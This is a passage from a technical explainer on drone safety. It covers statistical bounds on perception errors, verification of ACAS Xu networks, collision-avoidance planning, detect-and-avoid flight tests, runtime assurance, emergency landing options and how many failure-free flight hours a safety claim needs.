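These percentages are the average share of a 12-second run that the drone lost by crashing, not collision rates. A crash after nine seconds, for example, counted as 25%. If crashes happened halfway through on average, a figure of 18.4% would mean that about 37% of runs ended in a crash. To bound the collision rate itself, the researchers would have had to count every crash as 100%, regardless of when it happened.

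Farid and colleagues used the same theory to bound the errors of a failure predictor, a network that stops the drone if it predicts a crash from depth images. It must predict the crash about half a second ahead because the drone needs that long to stop. They tested it with randomly placed obstacles, then with extra obstacles hidden behind others.

| | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
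| Flights that would crash without the predictor, in simulation | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Wrong predictions in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Wrong predictions in real flights | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

All three errors in the real flights were false alarms, and the drone never crashed because of a missed warning. But one error in 15 flights is consistent with a true error rate as high as about 28%, so the flights can't confirm the 12.8% limit. The flights also didn't test a real camera. Farid and colleagues generated the depth images from the positions of the drone and obstacles, measured by motion capture, so the network was never tested on images with glare or a missing wire.

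The 12.8% limit covers missed crashes and false alarms together. Since 25.3% of flights would crash, a predictor could stay within the limit and still miss half the crashes. The researchers therefore also derived a separate bound for each kind of error. These bounds require enough examples of both crashes and safe flights.

Unlike a conformal bound, a PAC-Bayes bound holds for the particular training set with high probability, not just on average over many possible sets. The price is that it needs more data. Veer and Majumdar use a tighter version for low failure rates:

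(√(C + R) + √R)²

If the policy never fails in training and incurs no penalty for moving away from its starting point, this version guarantees a failure rate of at most about 0.5% with 4,000 courses and δ at 1%. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would take about 28 million courses. These experiments date from 2020 to 2022. A current network would probably crash less often, but the formula would still require as much data.

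A simulator can generate millions of courses, but the guarantee then applies only to new simulated courses. To extend it to real forests or streets, engineers would have to show that the simulator generates courses with the same probabilities as the real world.

### What the ACAS Xu proofs established

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, including combinations that tests would miss. In a well-known early example, *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) checked neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system recommends manoeuvres based on the positions and movements of the two aircraft at risk of colliding.

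Most of a network's calculations are weighted sums, which are easy to analyse. The difficulty comes from a step called a ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A tiny network outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where x is between −1 and 1, and the goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick method finds the range of each term separately. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that the output is at most 2. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound. The output is x when x is at least 0 and −x when x is negative, so it is never more than 1, which proves the property.

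Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main obstacle for this kind of solver. Reluplex solves the weighted sums first, temporarily allowing mismatches between the ReLUs' inputs and outputs. It then fixes the mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when these fixes aren't enough. This let Katz and colleagues verify networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

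*DeepSafe* (2017) describes the method as *sound and complete*, meaning that if it finishes, it has either proved the property or found an input that violates it. For example, engineers could check whether the network ever recommends a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. A proof would show that it never does so for any position, speed and heading in the range they specified.

Such a proof covers one recommendation at a time. It doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart over the following minute, because that depends on how the drone responds and on what the network recommends next. It also assumes that the network's position and speed inputs are correct. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) cites a 2022 paper that analysed the aircraft and network together, as a closed loop, for an early ACAS Xu prototype and concluded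 that the neural-network version was unsafe. That doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, since a series of individually permitted turns can end in a collision.

### Why camera images are harder

A rule about another aircraft on the left is easy to write down for a network whose inputs include that aircraft's position. A camera network instead receives pixels, which amount to 196,608 numbers for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, and nobody can write a formula that identifies every combination showing a person on a lawn. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) names this as a central difficulty, along with the computing time that realistic networks require.

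Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that a detector will still find the person in a particular image if each pixel becomes up to 2% brighter or darker. This rules out failures from slight noise in that image, but it doesn't cover the same person in fog or holding an umbrella. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the solver to convolutional networks, which many image detectors use. Faster solvers make it practical to check larger networks, but engineers still have to specify what the network should do.

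One workaround is to replace the camera and its network with a simpler model in the proof. For each true position of the drone, the model gives the range of positions that the network might report. Engineers can then verify the rest of the system using a few numbers as input instead of thousands of pixels. The proof no longer applies if the network reports a position outside the modelled range.

### From a bounded sensing error to a bounded path

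Reachability analysis calculates every position that a drone could reach, given limits on its errors. Suppose a drone is following a straight path and corrects 20% of its measured sideways deviation at each step. Its sensing error is at most s, and a gust can push it sideways by at most w per step. If its true deviation is now no more than e, its deviation after the next step is at most

0.8·e + 0.2·s + w

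With s at 0.5 m and w at 0.05 m, this is 0.8·e + 0.15. A drone that starts exactly on the path can be up to 0.15 m off after one step and 0.27 m after two. This bound keeps growing but never exceeds 0.75 m, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.75. The drone therefore stays inside a tube of radius 0.75 m around the path, whatever the order of the gusts and errors. If the planner widens this tube by the size of the drone and keeps it clear of obstacles, the drone can't hit them.

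Real methods do this for position, speed and tilt together. *VISION-SLS* (2026) calculates such tubes for a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor that navigates using colour images from an onboard camera. The quadrotor reached its target without violating a limit in any trial. A version that ignored the effect of its errors when planning succeeded in 29.47% of trials.

A manufacturer can often state a limit on the sensing error for a simple sensor within its working range. For a camera network, engineers usually have to estimate the limit from test images, and later errors can exceed the largest one found in testing. They could instead use a conformal bound that holds for a whole flight with 95% probability. The tube would then also hold on at least 95% of flights, but the proof would again depend on exchangeability.

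### When conditions differ from the data

Fog can break every one of these guarantees by making a proof's assumption false, even though the mathematics is still correct. If fog raises the sensing error in the tube example from 0.5 to 2 m, the drone can stray by up to 2.25 m, three times as far as the planner allowed for.

For conformal prediction, theory gives the size of the loss. The probability that the bound holds is at least

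1 − α − d

where d measures how much it matters which of the errors is the new one. It is the average, over all the old errors, of the change in probabilities when the new error trades places with an old one. If the errors are exchangeable, d is zero. If d is 0.1, a guarantee of 95% falls to 85%. However, Jang and colleagues point out that engineers can't calculate this limit in practice. The formula shows that a small shift does limited harm, but not whether the shift on a given day is small.

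Kim and Kim measured the loss on real sensor recordings made in bad weather, though not by drones. They calibrated one safety margin of 2.4 m for all weather, with a target of 90%. They then tried a margin that grows as visibility falls. The software estimates visibility from the number of lidar reflections.

| Weather | Coverage with one fixed margin | Coverage with a margin based on visibility |
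|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Light fog | 78.0% | 82.5% |
| Dense fog | 76.2% | 92.6% |
| Snow | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| Rain | 89.6% | 83.1% |

In dense fog, the fixed margin was too small in 24% of cases instead of the intended 10%. Basing the margin on visibility solved that by widening it to an average of 3.2 m. But coverage in light fog was still well below the target, and coverage in rain got worse. Calibrating separately for each labelled type of weather gave similar shortfalls in light fog and rain, perhaps because the test scenes differed from the calibration scenes in other ways.

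*Reweighting* deals with a shift that engineers can describe in advance. Each past error gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how common its conditions x will be in service, divided by how common they were in the data. Suppose 160 of 200 past errors come from daylight and 40 from dusk, but the drone will make 80% of its flights at dusk. Each daylight error gets a weight of 0.25 and each dusk error a weight of 4. The bound is now the value below which errors carry 95% of the total weight, with a small addition for the new error.

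The full 95% guarantee then holds for the new mix of conditions if the weights are correct and dusk in the new place produces the same kind of errors as dusk in the old one. A scratched lens would break the second condition. Because the 40 dusk errors now carry most of the weight, the 200 errors provide only about as much information as 62 equally weighted ones. Reweighting cannot help if the data contains no dusk flights.

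A drone can also cause a shift. If engineers calibrate a planner on how people and vehicles move, then use the result to make the drone fly less cautiously, the people and vehicles may react differently. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this kind of shift, which engineers can't describe beforehand because it depends on the planner they are still adjusting.

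*Adaptive conformal prediction*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. After each prediction, the software checks whether the error exceeded the bound and adjusts the risk setting for the next one:

α_next = α_now + γ·(α − m)

Here m is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, α is the target risk, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5% and γ at 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by almost one percentage point, which widens the next bound. Each success raises the setting slightly.

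This guarantees the long-run share of misses, even if conditions change in the worst possible way. If the setting starts at the target, the share of misses over T predictions differs from 5% by at most 96/T. That is about one percentage point after 10,000 predictions, but 16 points after the 600 predictions in one flight, so up to 21% of those could miss. The guarantee also doesn't cover any particular moment. Even if exactly 5% of the 600 predictions miss, all 30 misses could come in a row as the drone approaches a wire.

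The method also requires measuring the true error soon after each prediction. A drone that predicts where another aircraft will be in one second can do this by observing the aircraft again a second later. Kim and Kim note that a drone making a single pass through unfamiliar surroundings never obtains the true distance to the obstacles it has passed. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) tested adaptive bounds on a simulated quadrotor whose motion noise changed over time, with 100 runs per method. Even if all 100 runs were safe, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

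How much a shift weakens a PAC-Bayes bound depends on how much the probabilities of different environments change. If the probability of every set of environments changes by at most 10 percentage points, the average cost rises by at most 10 points, so Veer and Majumdar's limit of 21.6% would become 31.6%. As with conformal prediction, the size of the shift is usually unknown.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, turned this weakness into a test. If the average cost over n new flights exceeds the guaranteed limit by τ, the chance of a result at least that bad without a harmful shift is at most

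e^(−2nτ²)

as long as the limit itself is valid. Suppose the limit is 20%. If ten flights have an average cost of 60%, this chance is about 4%, which is good evidence of a shift. If the average cost is 40%, the chance is 45%, and it would take 38 flights at that level to bring it below 5%.

The researchers tried this with a real drone, again using depth images generated from motion capture, and flew it ten times in each setting. They scored each flight by how close the drone came to an obstacle, so a near miss counted even without a crash. The test detected a shift when a fan produced wind of about 5 m/s, although wind doesn't appear in a depth image and a monitor that checks only the network's output would have missed the shift. When they placed the obstacles closer together, ten flights weren't enough to establish a shift with 95% confidence.

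As Farid and colleagues acknowledge, the drone has to suffer the effects of the new conditions before the test can detect them. An operator could use the test when moving a fleet to a new town, starting with a few flights over empty ground, but it can't warn a single drone that has just flown into fog.

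## How can a drone act safely when it is unsure or its perception has failed?

A drone that flies into fog must still choose an action, even if the assumptions behind its safety guarantees no longer hold. It can weigh a detour against the risk of a collision, move to get a better view, hand control to a simpler program, or end the flight. Each option still requires some information that remains reliable in the fog.

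### Weighing a collision against a detour

Suppose hitting a wire costs 1,000 and flying around it costs 10, in units that cover damage, danger to people and delay. If p is the probability of a wire on the direct route, flying straight on has an expected cost of 1,000·p. The detour is cheaper when

1,000·p > 10, or p > 1%

The drone should therefore detour around many suspected wires that turn out not to exist. If p, the probability that a wire is there, is 3%, then 97 out of 100 detours are unnecessary. But the 100 detours cost 1,000 in total, and the three collisions they prevent would have cost 3,000.

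This rule fails when the detector is overconfident, because even a correct 1% threshold is then applied to a wrong probability. Suppose the detector gives a 0.1% chance of a wire, so the drone flies straight on, but 3% of the scenes with this score contain one. Over 1,000 such scenes, flying on would lead to a total loss of 30,000, compared with 10,000 for detouring.

Temperature scaling, the correction described earlier, can change the drone's decision without changing the detector's label. For a detector that chooses between "wire" and "no wire," dividing the raw scores by 2 raises a 0.1% probability of a wire to 3.1%, so the drone now detours even though the label is still "no wire." Developers can't easily check such small probabilities, because if 0.1% is correct, 10,000 scenes given that probability contain only about ten wires.

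The drone can also slow down and look again. Suppose this costs 2, the chance of a wire is 3%, and a second look misses 5% of wires and never raises a false alarm. The expected cost is

2 + 0.03 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000) ≈ 3.8

That is better than detouring at once (10) or flying straight on (30). But if the second look misses more than about 26% of wires, detouring at once is better. This could easily happen if the glare that hid the wire the first time is still there.

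### How ACAS X plans a series of choices

Avoiding another aircraft takes several decisions, and each one affects the next. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) describes such a problem with the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a penalty for each outcome. It is "partially observable" because the sensors give only noisy evidence of the current state. The software therefore keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state the aircraft might be in. If the sensors showed the state exactly, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which is much easier to solve.

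ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to succeed TCAS, which airliners have carried since the 1990s. TCAS uses hand-written rules, whereas ACAS X looks up the penalty for each manoeuvre in a large table. Engineers compute this table before any flight by *dynamic programming*, which starts at the moment of collision and works backwards (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

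For example, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, each step spent climbing carries a penalty of 10, and the two aircraft are at the same height one step before they meet. If the drone does nothing, there is an 80% chance that they stay level and collide, so the expected penalty is 800. Climbing reduces that chance to 25% and the expected penalty to 260, which is 10 for the climb plus 250 for the remaining collision risk. If the drone is already safely above the other aircraft, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 10, because there is a 1% chance that it drifts back to the same height.

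The software then uses these results to evaluate the previous step. Climbing from the same height adds a penalty of 10 and leaves a 25% chance of still being level (penalty 260) and a 75% chance of being clear (penalty 10). The expected total is 10 + 0.25 × 260 + 0.75 × 10 = 82.5.

| Time before the aircraft meet | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of climbing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 800 | 260 |
| 2 steps | 210 | 82.5 |

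The real table for vertical manoeuvres has five variables: the difference in height, the two vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. That time replaces the variables for horizontal motion, which a climb can't change, and keeps the table manageable. With 20 values for each variable, five variables give 3.2 million states, while seven would give 1.28 billion. Engineers have also compressed ACAS X tables into neural networks, including the ACAS Xu networks that Reluplex checked.

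The calculation assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random and that pilots respond after a random delay. It also applies a small penalty to every instruction, and to strengthening or reversing one, so that the system doesn't interrupt flights needlessly. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, tuning ACAS X to balance these penalties against safety took 15 months.

ACAS X accounts for sensor uncertainty during the flight. The tracking software supplies several possible states, each with a weight. ACAS X looks up the penalty for every action in each state, takes the weighted average for each action, and chooses the action with the lowest average. Suppose the table contains these penalties:

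| Action | If the other aircraft is slightly higher | If it is slightly lower |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 200 | 20 |
| Descend | 20 | 200 |
| Wait | 60 | 60 |

If the other aircraft is equally likely to be higher or lower, climbing and descending each carry an average penalty of 110, so waiting is best. If a new measurement raises the chance that the aircraft is higher to 90%, the average penalty for descending falls to 38, and the drone should descend. But if the tracker is overconfident and the other aircraft is actually lower, the drone will descend towards it.

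This shortcut, called QMDP, makes the lookup fast enough to use in flight. However, the offline calculation treats the state as known exactly, so the table assigns no value to manoeuvring only to get a better view.

The tracks can also be false. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) cites FAA guidance that both TCAS and ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, can give false instructions. In some cases, an aircraft briefly tracks itself as a threat.

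### The version for small drones

ACAS sXu is for drones of up to 55 lb (25 kg), so Amazon's 35 kg MK30 would be too heavy. Small drones often can't climb as fast as airliners, so ACAS sXu also recommends turns. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) adds that the drone versions allow an automated response instead of relying on a pilot. ACAS X can also penalize certain maneuvers during the flight, such as descending near the ground. A delivery drone cruising at 55 m would have little room to descend.

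Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems*, tested the detect-and-avoid system ACAS sXu in crowded simulated airspace. The Boeing team placed four aircraft at the same height in an area about 20 km across and simulated 122,416 arrangements of their routes. At least two aircraft came within 2,000 ft (610 m) of each other in 4.1% of the arrangements. The detours raised fuel use by 20.7%.

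In about 1 arrangement in 600, an aircraft had not arrived after 1,000 seconds. Aircraft would avoid each other, turn back towards their routes and meet again. The standards for these systems specify how to avoid a collision but not how to resume the flight afterwards. Giving each aircraft a fixed priority almost eliminated these repeated manoeuvres, but close approaches rose to 20%.

These figures show that a sensible manoeuvre for one pair of aircraft can create a new conflict when there are four. They don't predict how often ACAS sXu would fail in service, because the traffic was deliberately dense, the aircraft could only turn, and aircraft can come closer than 610 m without nearly colliding.

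### Limiting the risk, and moving to see better

The rule for detours requires someone to put a price on a collision. A *chance constraint* instead limits its probability. The planner chooses the cheapest route that satisfies

P(collision) ≤ δ

where δ is the accepted risk. Suppose a drone passes to one side of a pole, and the error in its estimate of the pole's position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 m. For a risk of 0.1%, the drone needs a margin of 3.09·σ, or about 1.5 m, beyond its own width. If it passes 20 such poles and the risk for the whole route must stay within 0.1%, the union bound allows 0.005% for each, and the margin grows to 1.9 m.

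Overconfidence is as harmful to a chance constraint as it is to the cost rule. If σ is really 1 m, the 1.5 m margin gives a 6% risk of hitting the pole instead of 0.1%. A chance constraint can also rule out every route, for instance in a narrow passage in fog. The drone then needs another plan, such as stopping.

The best response to a large σ is often to reduce it. Slowing down gives the camera more images of an obstacle before the drone reaches it, reduces motion blur and shortens the stopping distance. Slowing down works well for wires and trees but is less useful against aircraft. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that studies found little benefit from speed changes in the last moments before a mid-air collision.

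Climbing can take the drone above trees and wires and show it more of the ground. In haze, the loss of contrast described earlier can outweigh that benefit.

*Turning the camera or shifting the drone* can resolve a particular doubt. Two cameras mounted side by side have trouble measuring the distance to a horizontal wire, because it looks almost the same in both images. If the drone climbs half a metre, the wire shifts vertically in the picture, and the software can calculate its distance from that shift. The approximate error is

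z²·e / (f·b)

where z is the distance, e is the error in the shift in pixels, f is the focal length in pixels and b is how far the camera has moved. With z at 20 m, e at half a pixel and f at 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 10 cm gives an error of 2 m. Moving it 50 cm reduces the error to 0.4 m, provided that the drone knows accurately how far it has moved.

### Detecting aircraft that broadcast no position

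Many crewed aircraft broadcast their position by radio, using a system called ADS-B. A drone with a receiver can avoid them in fog or darkness. Some gliders and ultralights broadcast nothing, so the drone has to find them with its own camera or radar.

The usual measure of success is the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = P(near miss with the system) / P(near miss without it)

A near miss occurs when two aircraft come within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically of each other. A ratio of 0.3 means that 30 out of 100 near misses still happen.

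ASTM, a standards organisation, sets this limit of 0.3 for small drones encountering crewed aircraft that lack ADS-B. It sets a limit of 0.5 for losing *well clear*, a larger safe separation that extends to 2,000 ft horizontally. The current edition of the standard, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), covers encounters with crewed aircraft in lower-risk airspace, so a drone that meets it could still be poor at avoiding other drones. ASTM is drafting a separate standard, *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements*, for aircraft that broadcast their position, and its limits may differ.

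A ratio of 0.3 is weak compared with that of TCAS, which works with aircraft that carry transponders. In simulations cited by Katz, Moss and colleagues, TCAS cut collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a ratio of about 0.13) when one aircraft had it, and by about 62 (a ratio of about 0.016) when both had it and followed its instructions.

For aircraft that don't broadcast their position, the better comparison is with human pilots looking out of the window. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), an FAA-funded university study still marked as awaiting the agency's review, measured how well pilots spotted other aircraft and simulated encounters using data from 137 pilots. It found that ASTM's limits broadly matched the pilots' performance. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) estimates better risk ratios for crewed aircraft,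 between 0.004 and 0.24, when both pilots are looking. It still concludes that ASTM's limit is at least as safe once the calculation includes the chance that a near miss with a small drone becomes a collision.

The number of near misses depends on the traffic as well as the risk ratio. ASTM assumes that encounters happen no more than once every four days on average. A drone with the same risk ratio would have more near misses in a busier place.

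Flight tests show how hard it is to detect other aircraft. In *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023*, Ellis and Jennings (2024) describe tests of one camera system and two radars mounted on a helicopter that stood in for a drone. A second helicopter and a training aeroplane flew towards or past it on 80 runs. On average, the systems first detected the other aircraft 20 to 40 seconds before the closest approach.

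The camera system, Casia X, made its first detection at an average distance of 1,103 m (standard deviation 456 m). It raised no false alarms, but it did have misses, which depended almost entirely on the background.

| Position of the other aircraft | Runs | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Above the horizon | 59 | 2 |
| Below the horizon | 18 | 18 |

Ellis and Jennings suggest that tuning the camera to avoid false alarms made it worse at finding aircraft against the ground. They didn't test the camera with a low sun behind the other aircraft, so the miss rate above the horizon may be higher than the 3% they report.

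Detection at the average range of 1,103 m also leaves little time to react. Two aircraft closing at 85 m/s would reach the 610 m separation limit in about six seconds. If the first detection comes one standard deviation closer, at about 650 m, they would reach it in about half a second. Ellis and Jennings conclude that sending the data to a remote pilot and waiting for a decision would take too long at such speeds.

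These tests are more than three years old, but a newer camera system had the same weakness. In simulations for *Demonstrating ViSafe*, the risk ratio was 0.1 when the other aircraft was above the horizon and 0.91 when it was below. The study set its own threshold for an unsafe distance, so these values are not directly comparable with ASTM's limit. A delivery drone benefits from flying low, because most crewed aircraft then appear against the sky. The weakness is more serious for a drone that flies above a low helicopter or a crop duster.

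### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can't fully verify a complex planner, but they can add a monitor that checks it and a simple, verified backup that takes over when the drone nears a safety limit. This design is called *runtime assurance*, and ASTM's standard practice F3269 describes it for aircraft.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the backup's only job is to brake, and the drone from the earlier stopping example is flying at 10 m/s, so it needs 13 m to stop. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, in which the drone can fly another metre, and the sensor may overestimate the distance by 0.8 m. The switching condition is therefore

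measured distance < 13 + 1 + 0.8 = 14.8 m

As long as those figures are right, the drone will stop in time whatever mistake the complex planner makes, so engineers only have to verify the monitor, the switch and the brakes.

The system in *Demonstrating ViSafe* is a flight-tested example of a related design. Its safety controller adjusts the planned command instead of replacing it outright. It uses a *control barrier function*, which restricts how quickly the drone may approach a limit. In its simplest form, the rule is

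closing speed ≤ λ·s

where s is the remaining distance to the minimum separation. With λ at 0.2 per second, the drone may close at 20 m/s when it has 100 m to spare, but only at 10 m/s when it has 50 m. ViSafe uses a more elaborate function that also accounts for turning and acceleration. Fifty times a second, its software looks for the command u that satisfies the rule and differs least from the planned command u_plan, by minimising |u − u_plan|². If the plan is already safe, nothing changes.

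The researchers flew test encounters with closing speeds of up to 144 km/h. Seventeen encounters broke the minimum separation without the safety controller, compared with four when it was used. In all four, the other aircraft was below the horizon.

Those four cases show the main weakness of runtime assurance. ViSafe's safety controller gets the other aircraft's position from the same cameras and detector as the rest of the system. If the detector misses the aircraft, the barrier function has no distance as input, and the drone continues on its planned route. *Demonstrating ViSafe* acknowledges that its formal guarantee would require a detector that never misses anything.

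The braking example fails in the same way. If fog makes the sensor overestimate distance by 3 m instead of 0.8 m, the monitor switches too late, and the drone can hit the obstacle at almost 5 m/s. If the obstacle is a wire that the sensor can't detect, the monitor never switches.

A backup helps most when it needs less information than the planner, or different information. For example, if the cameras fail, a multirotor could use its gyroscopes, barometer and stored map to stop and climb above every mapped obstacle. It could still hit an aircraft or something missing from the map, but fog on the lens couldn't disable both the planner and the backup.

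### Last resorts

When a drone cannot continue safely, it has to choose how to interrupt or end the flight. The gentler options generally require more information, so a perception failure tends to rule them out first.

| Action | Information and conditions it needs | Risk if it happens unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Movement over the ground; spare battery | Drains the battery and blocks the route |
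| Return home | Position, a clear route and enough battery | Sends the drone back through bad weather |
| Emergency landing | Height, a view of the ground and a site within reach | Lands the drone near people |
| Parachute | Evidence of a fall, enough height and stopped motors | Lets the wind carry a healthy drone into a road |
| Flight termination | Knowledge that the area below is empty | Destroys a healthy drone and may kill someone |

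*Hovering* gives the software time to recover, but a drone that can't measure its movement over the ground drifts with the wind, as happens under jamming. *Returning home* works better when the drone has lost its radio link than when it has lost track of its position.

*Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) shows how the right choice depends on the mission. In one plan for deliveries to an offshore wind farm, the drone returns home if it can and otherwise deliberately crashes into the sea. A cargo drone flying between airports can divert to a third one. A drone carrying aid to a disaster area may have neither option, because nobody knows which ground is empty, and aid workers may need the drone for the next delivery.

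### Choosing a place to land

For a *vision-based emergency landing*, the software first looks for flat ground using lidar or stereo images. It labels the surfaces to reject water and roads, and rules out areas close to people or vehicles. Then it works out which sites the drone can reach. A damaged drone that moves forward at 5 m/s while sinking at 2 m/s can travel 150 m horizontally from a height of 60 m. The drone must keep checking the chosen site on the way down, since someone may walk onto it.

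Mejias and Roberts, of Queensland University of Technology, point out in Aerospace Testing International (2026) that the safest site isn't always the nearest. They also argue that industry and regulators focus far more on preventing failures than on what an aircraft does after one.

The safest landing site can depend on how well the software detects people. Suppose a nearby lawn has a 20% chance of being occupied and a more distant field has a 5% chance, but the drone has a 3% chance of crashing before it reaches the field. If the detector normally finds 90% of people and finds nobody at either site, the chance that someone is there falls to 2.4% for the lawn and 0.5% for the field. Adding the crash risk brings the field's total to about 3.5%, so the lawn is safer.

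At night, the field becomes the safer choice. With the 0.3% recall from the night images in *AegisBench*, a lawn that appears empty still has a 20% chance of being occupied, while the field's total risk is about 8%. Software that still used its daytime accuracy figure would wrongly choose the lawn. A good test of landing-site selection therefore has to include occupied sites in poor light as well as uneven ground on a clear day.

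### Parachutes and flight termination

A parachute needs much less perception. Accelerometers can detect a fall, and the motors have to stop so that the propellers don't cut the lines. A 35 kg drone that falls 60 m without a parachute hits the ground at about 34 m/s, ignoring air resistance. If a parachute slows it to 5 m/s, it hits with about 1/47 of the energy. But the parachute doesn't control where the drone lands. Descending 60 m at 5 m/s takes 12 seconds, and a 5 m/s wind would carry the drone 60 m sideways as it descends.

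*Flight termination* means deliberately ending the flight, usually by stopping the motors. It can keep an uncontrollable drone from reaching a crowd or an airport, but only if the ground below is clear.

A system that deploys a parachute or cuts the motors can also cause accidents. Suppose a drone loses control once in 100,000 flight hours, while a faulty sensor triggers the parachute once in 10,000. Ten of every eleven activations would bring down a drone that was still under control. The two MK30s at Pendleton could still fly when their software cut the motors.

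Under the same cost rule, if a crash costs 1,000 and a parachute landing costs 300, the software should release the parachute only when the chance of a crash exceeds 30%, compared with 1% for the detour. Two independent signs, such as accelerometers registering free fall and a barometer showing a rapid descent, could give it that confidence. But a free fall from 60 m lasts only 3.5 seconds, and the parachute needs part of that time to open, so each extra check to prevent a false release also increases the chance of releasing too late.

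## How much testing would prove a drone safe, and what do regulators ask for?

Backups and parachutes limit the harm when a drone fails, but before it flies over a town, someone also has to judge how often it will fail. A long record of flights without failures is the most direct evidence, and a short calculation shows how much it can prove.

### The 3/T rule

Assume that a drone fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per flight hour. The chance that it flies T hours without a failure is

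P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. At 95% confidence, engineers rule out every rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

A drone that has flown 3,000 hours without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1 per 1,000 hours. Showing that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁶ per hour takes 3 million failure-free hours. One drone flying day and night would need 342 years to log those hours, and 1,000 drones flying eight hours a day would need just over a year.

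A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the test would have to run for 4.7 million hours instead.

The drone also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. If its true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁶ per hour, it has only a 5% chance of flying 3 million hours without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, it can fail at most about once in 28 million hours.

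Small test programmes prove very little by this standard. If a kind of failure never occurred in the MK30's 1,070 test hours, the upper bound on its rate would still be about one in 360 hours.

### Why an update or a new city weakens the record

The failure rate λ applies to one version of a drone flying in one mix of conditions, so each software update restarts the count of flight hours. If a company updates the flight software every month, 1,000 drones flying eight hours a day collect 240,000 hours on each version. Even with no failures, those hours only limit the rate to 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 12 times the target.

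Flight hours from before a software update still count if the developers can show that the update doesn't affect the failure being tested for. This is easy to show for a change to the customer's ordering app but hard for a retrained detector, because training can change every weight in the network. The two MK30s at Pendleton crashed after a software update that gave them wrong altitude data, so their flights on the old software were a poor guide to how the new version would perform.

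Developers can run new software on recordings of old flights, which is inexpensive and catches many mistakes. But the recordings contain only what the cameras captured along the old route. If the new software would have steered the drone left at a tree where the old software steered it right, the recording can't show what would have happened.

Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, the designer must confirm that any difference from the tested configuration doesn't undermine the test results. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in where and how they operate.

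Even if a drone and its software stay the same, a new city changes the mix of conditions it flies in. A fleet might have 3 million failure-free hours, of which 1% were in fog. Those 30,000 hours put an upper limit of only 1 in 10,000 hours on the failure rate in fog. If the new city is foggy 20% of the time, the overall failure rate there could be 1 in 50,000 hours, which is 20 times the limit of 1 in 1 million established in the original city.

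### Searching for rare failures in a simulator

A simulated drone can crash as often as necessary. Even at real-time speed, 1,000 computers could simulate 3 million hours of flight in about four months. Nearly all of those hours would be uneventful, so researchers look for ways to reach the failures sooner.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. If p(x) is the probability of conditions x in service and q(x) is their probability in the simulator, the estimated chance of failure per flight is

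p̂ = (1/N) · Σ I(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

where N is the number of simulated flights and I is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts for less the more the simulator has exaggerated its cause.

For example, suppose one flight in 100,000 meets a thin wire in front of a low sun, and engineers put this combination into one simulated flight in ten. Each simulated flight with the combination gets a weight of 10⁻⁵/10⁻¹, or 10⁻⁴. In 1,000 simulated flights, about 100 meet the wire. If 40 of those crash, the estimate is 40 × 10⁻⁴/1,000, or 4 crashes per million flights. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million flights to produce 40 such crashes.

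The estimate depends on p(x), the probability assigned to each set of flight conditions. If low sun and wires actually coincide on one flight in 10,000, the true crash rate is ten times higher than the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

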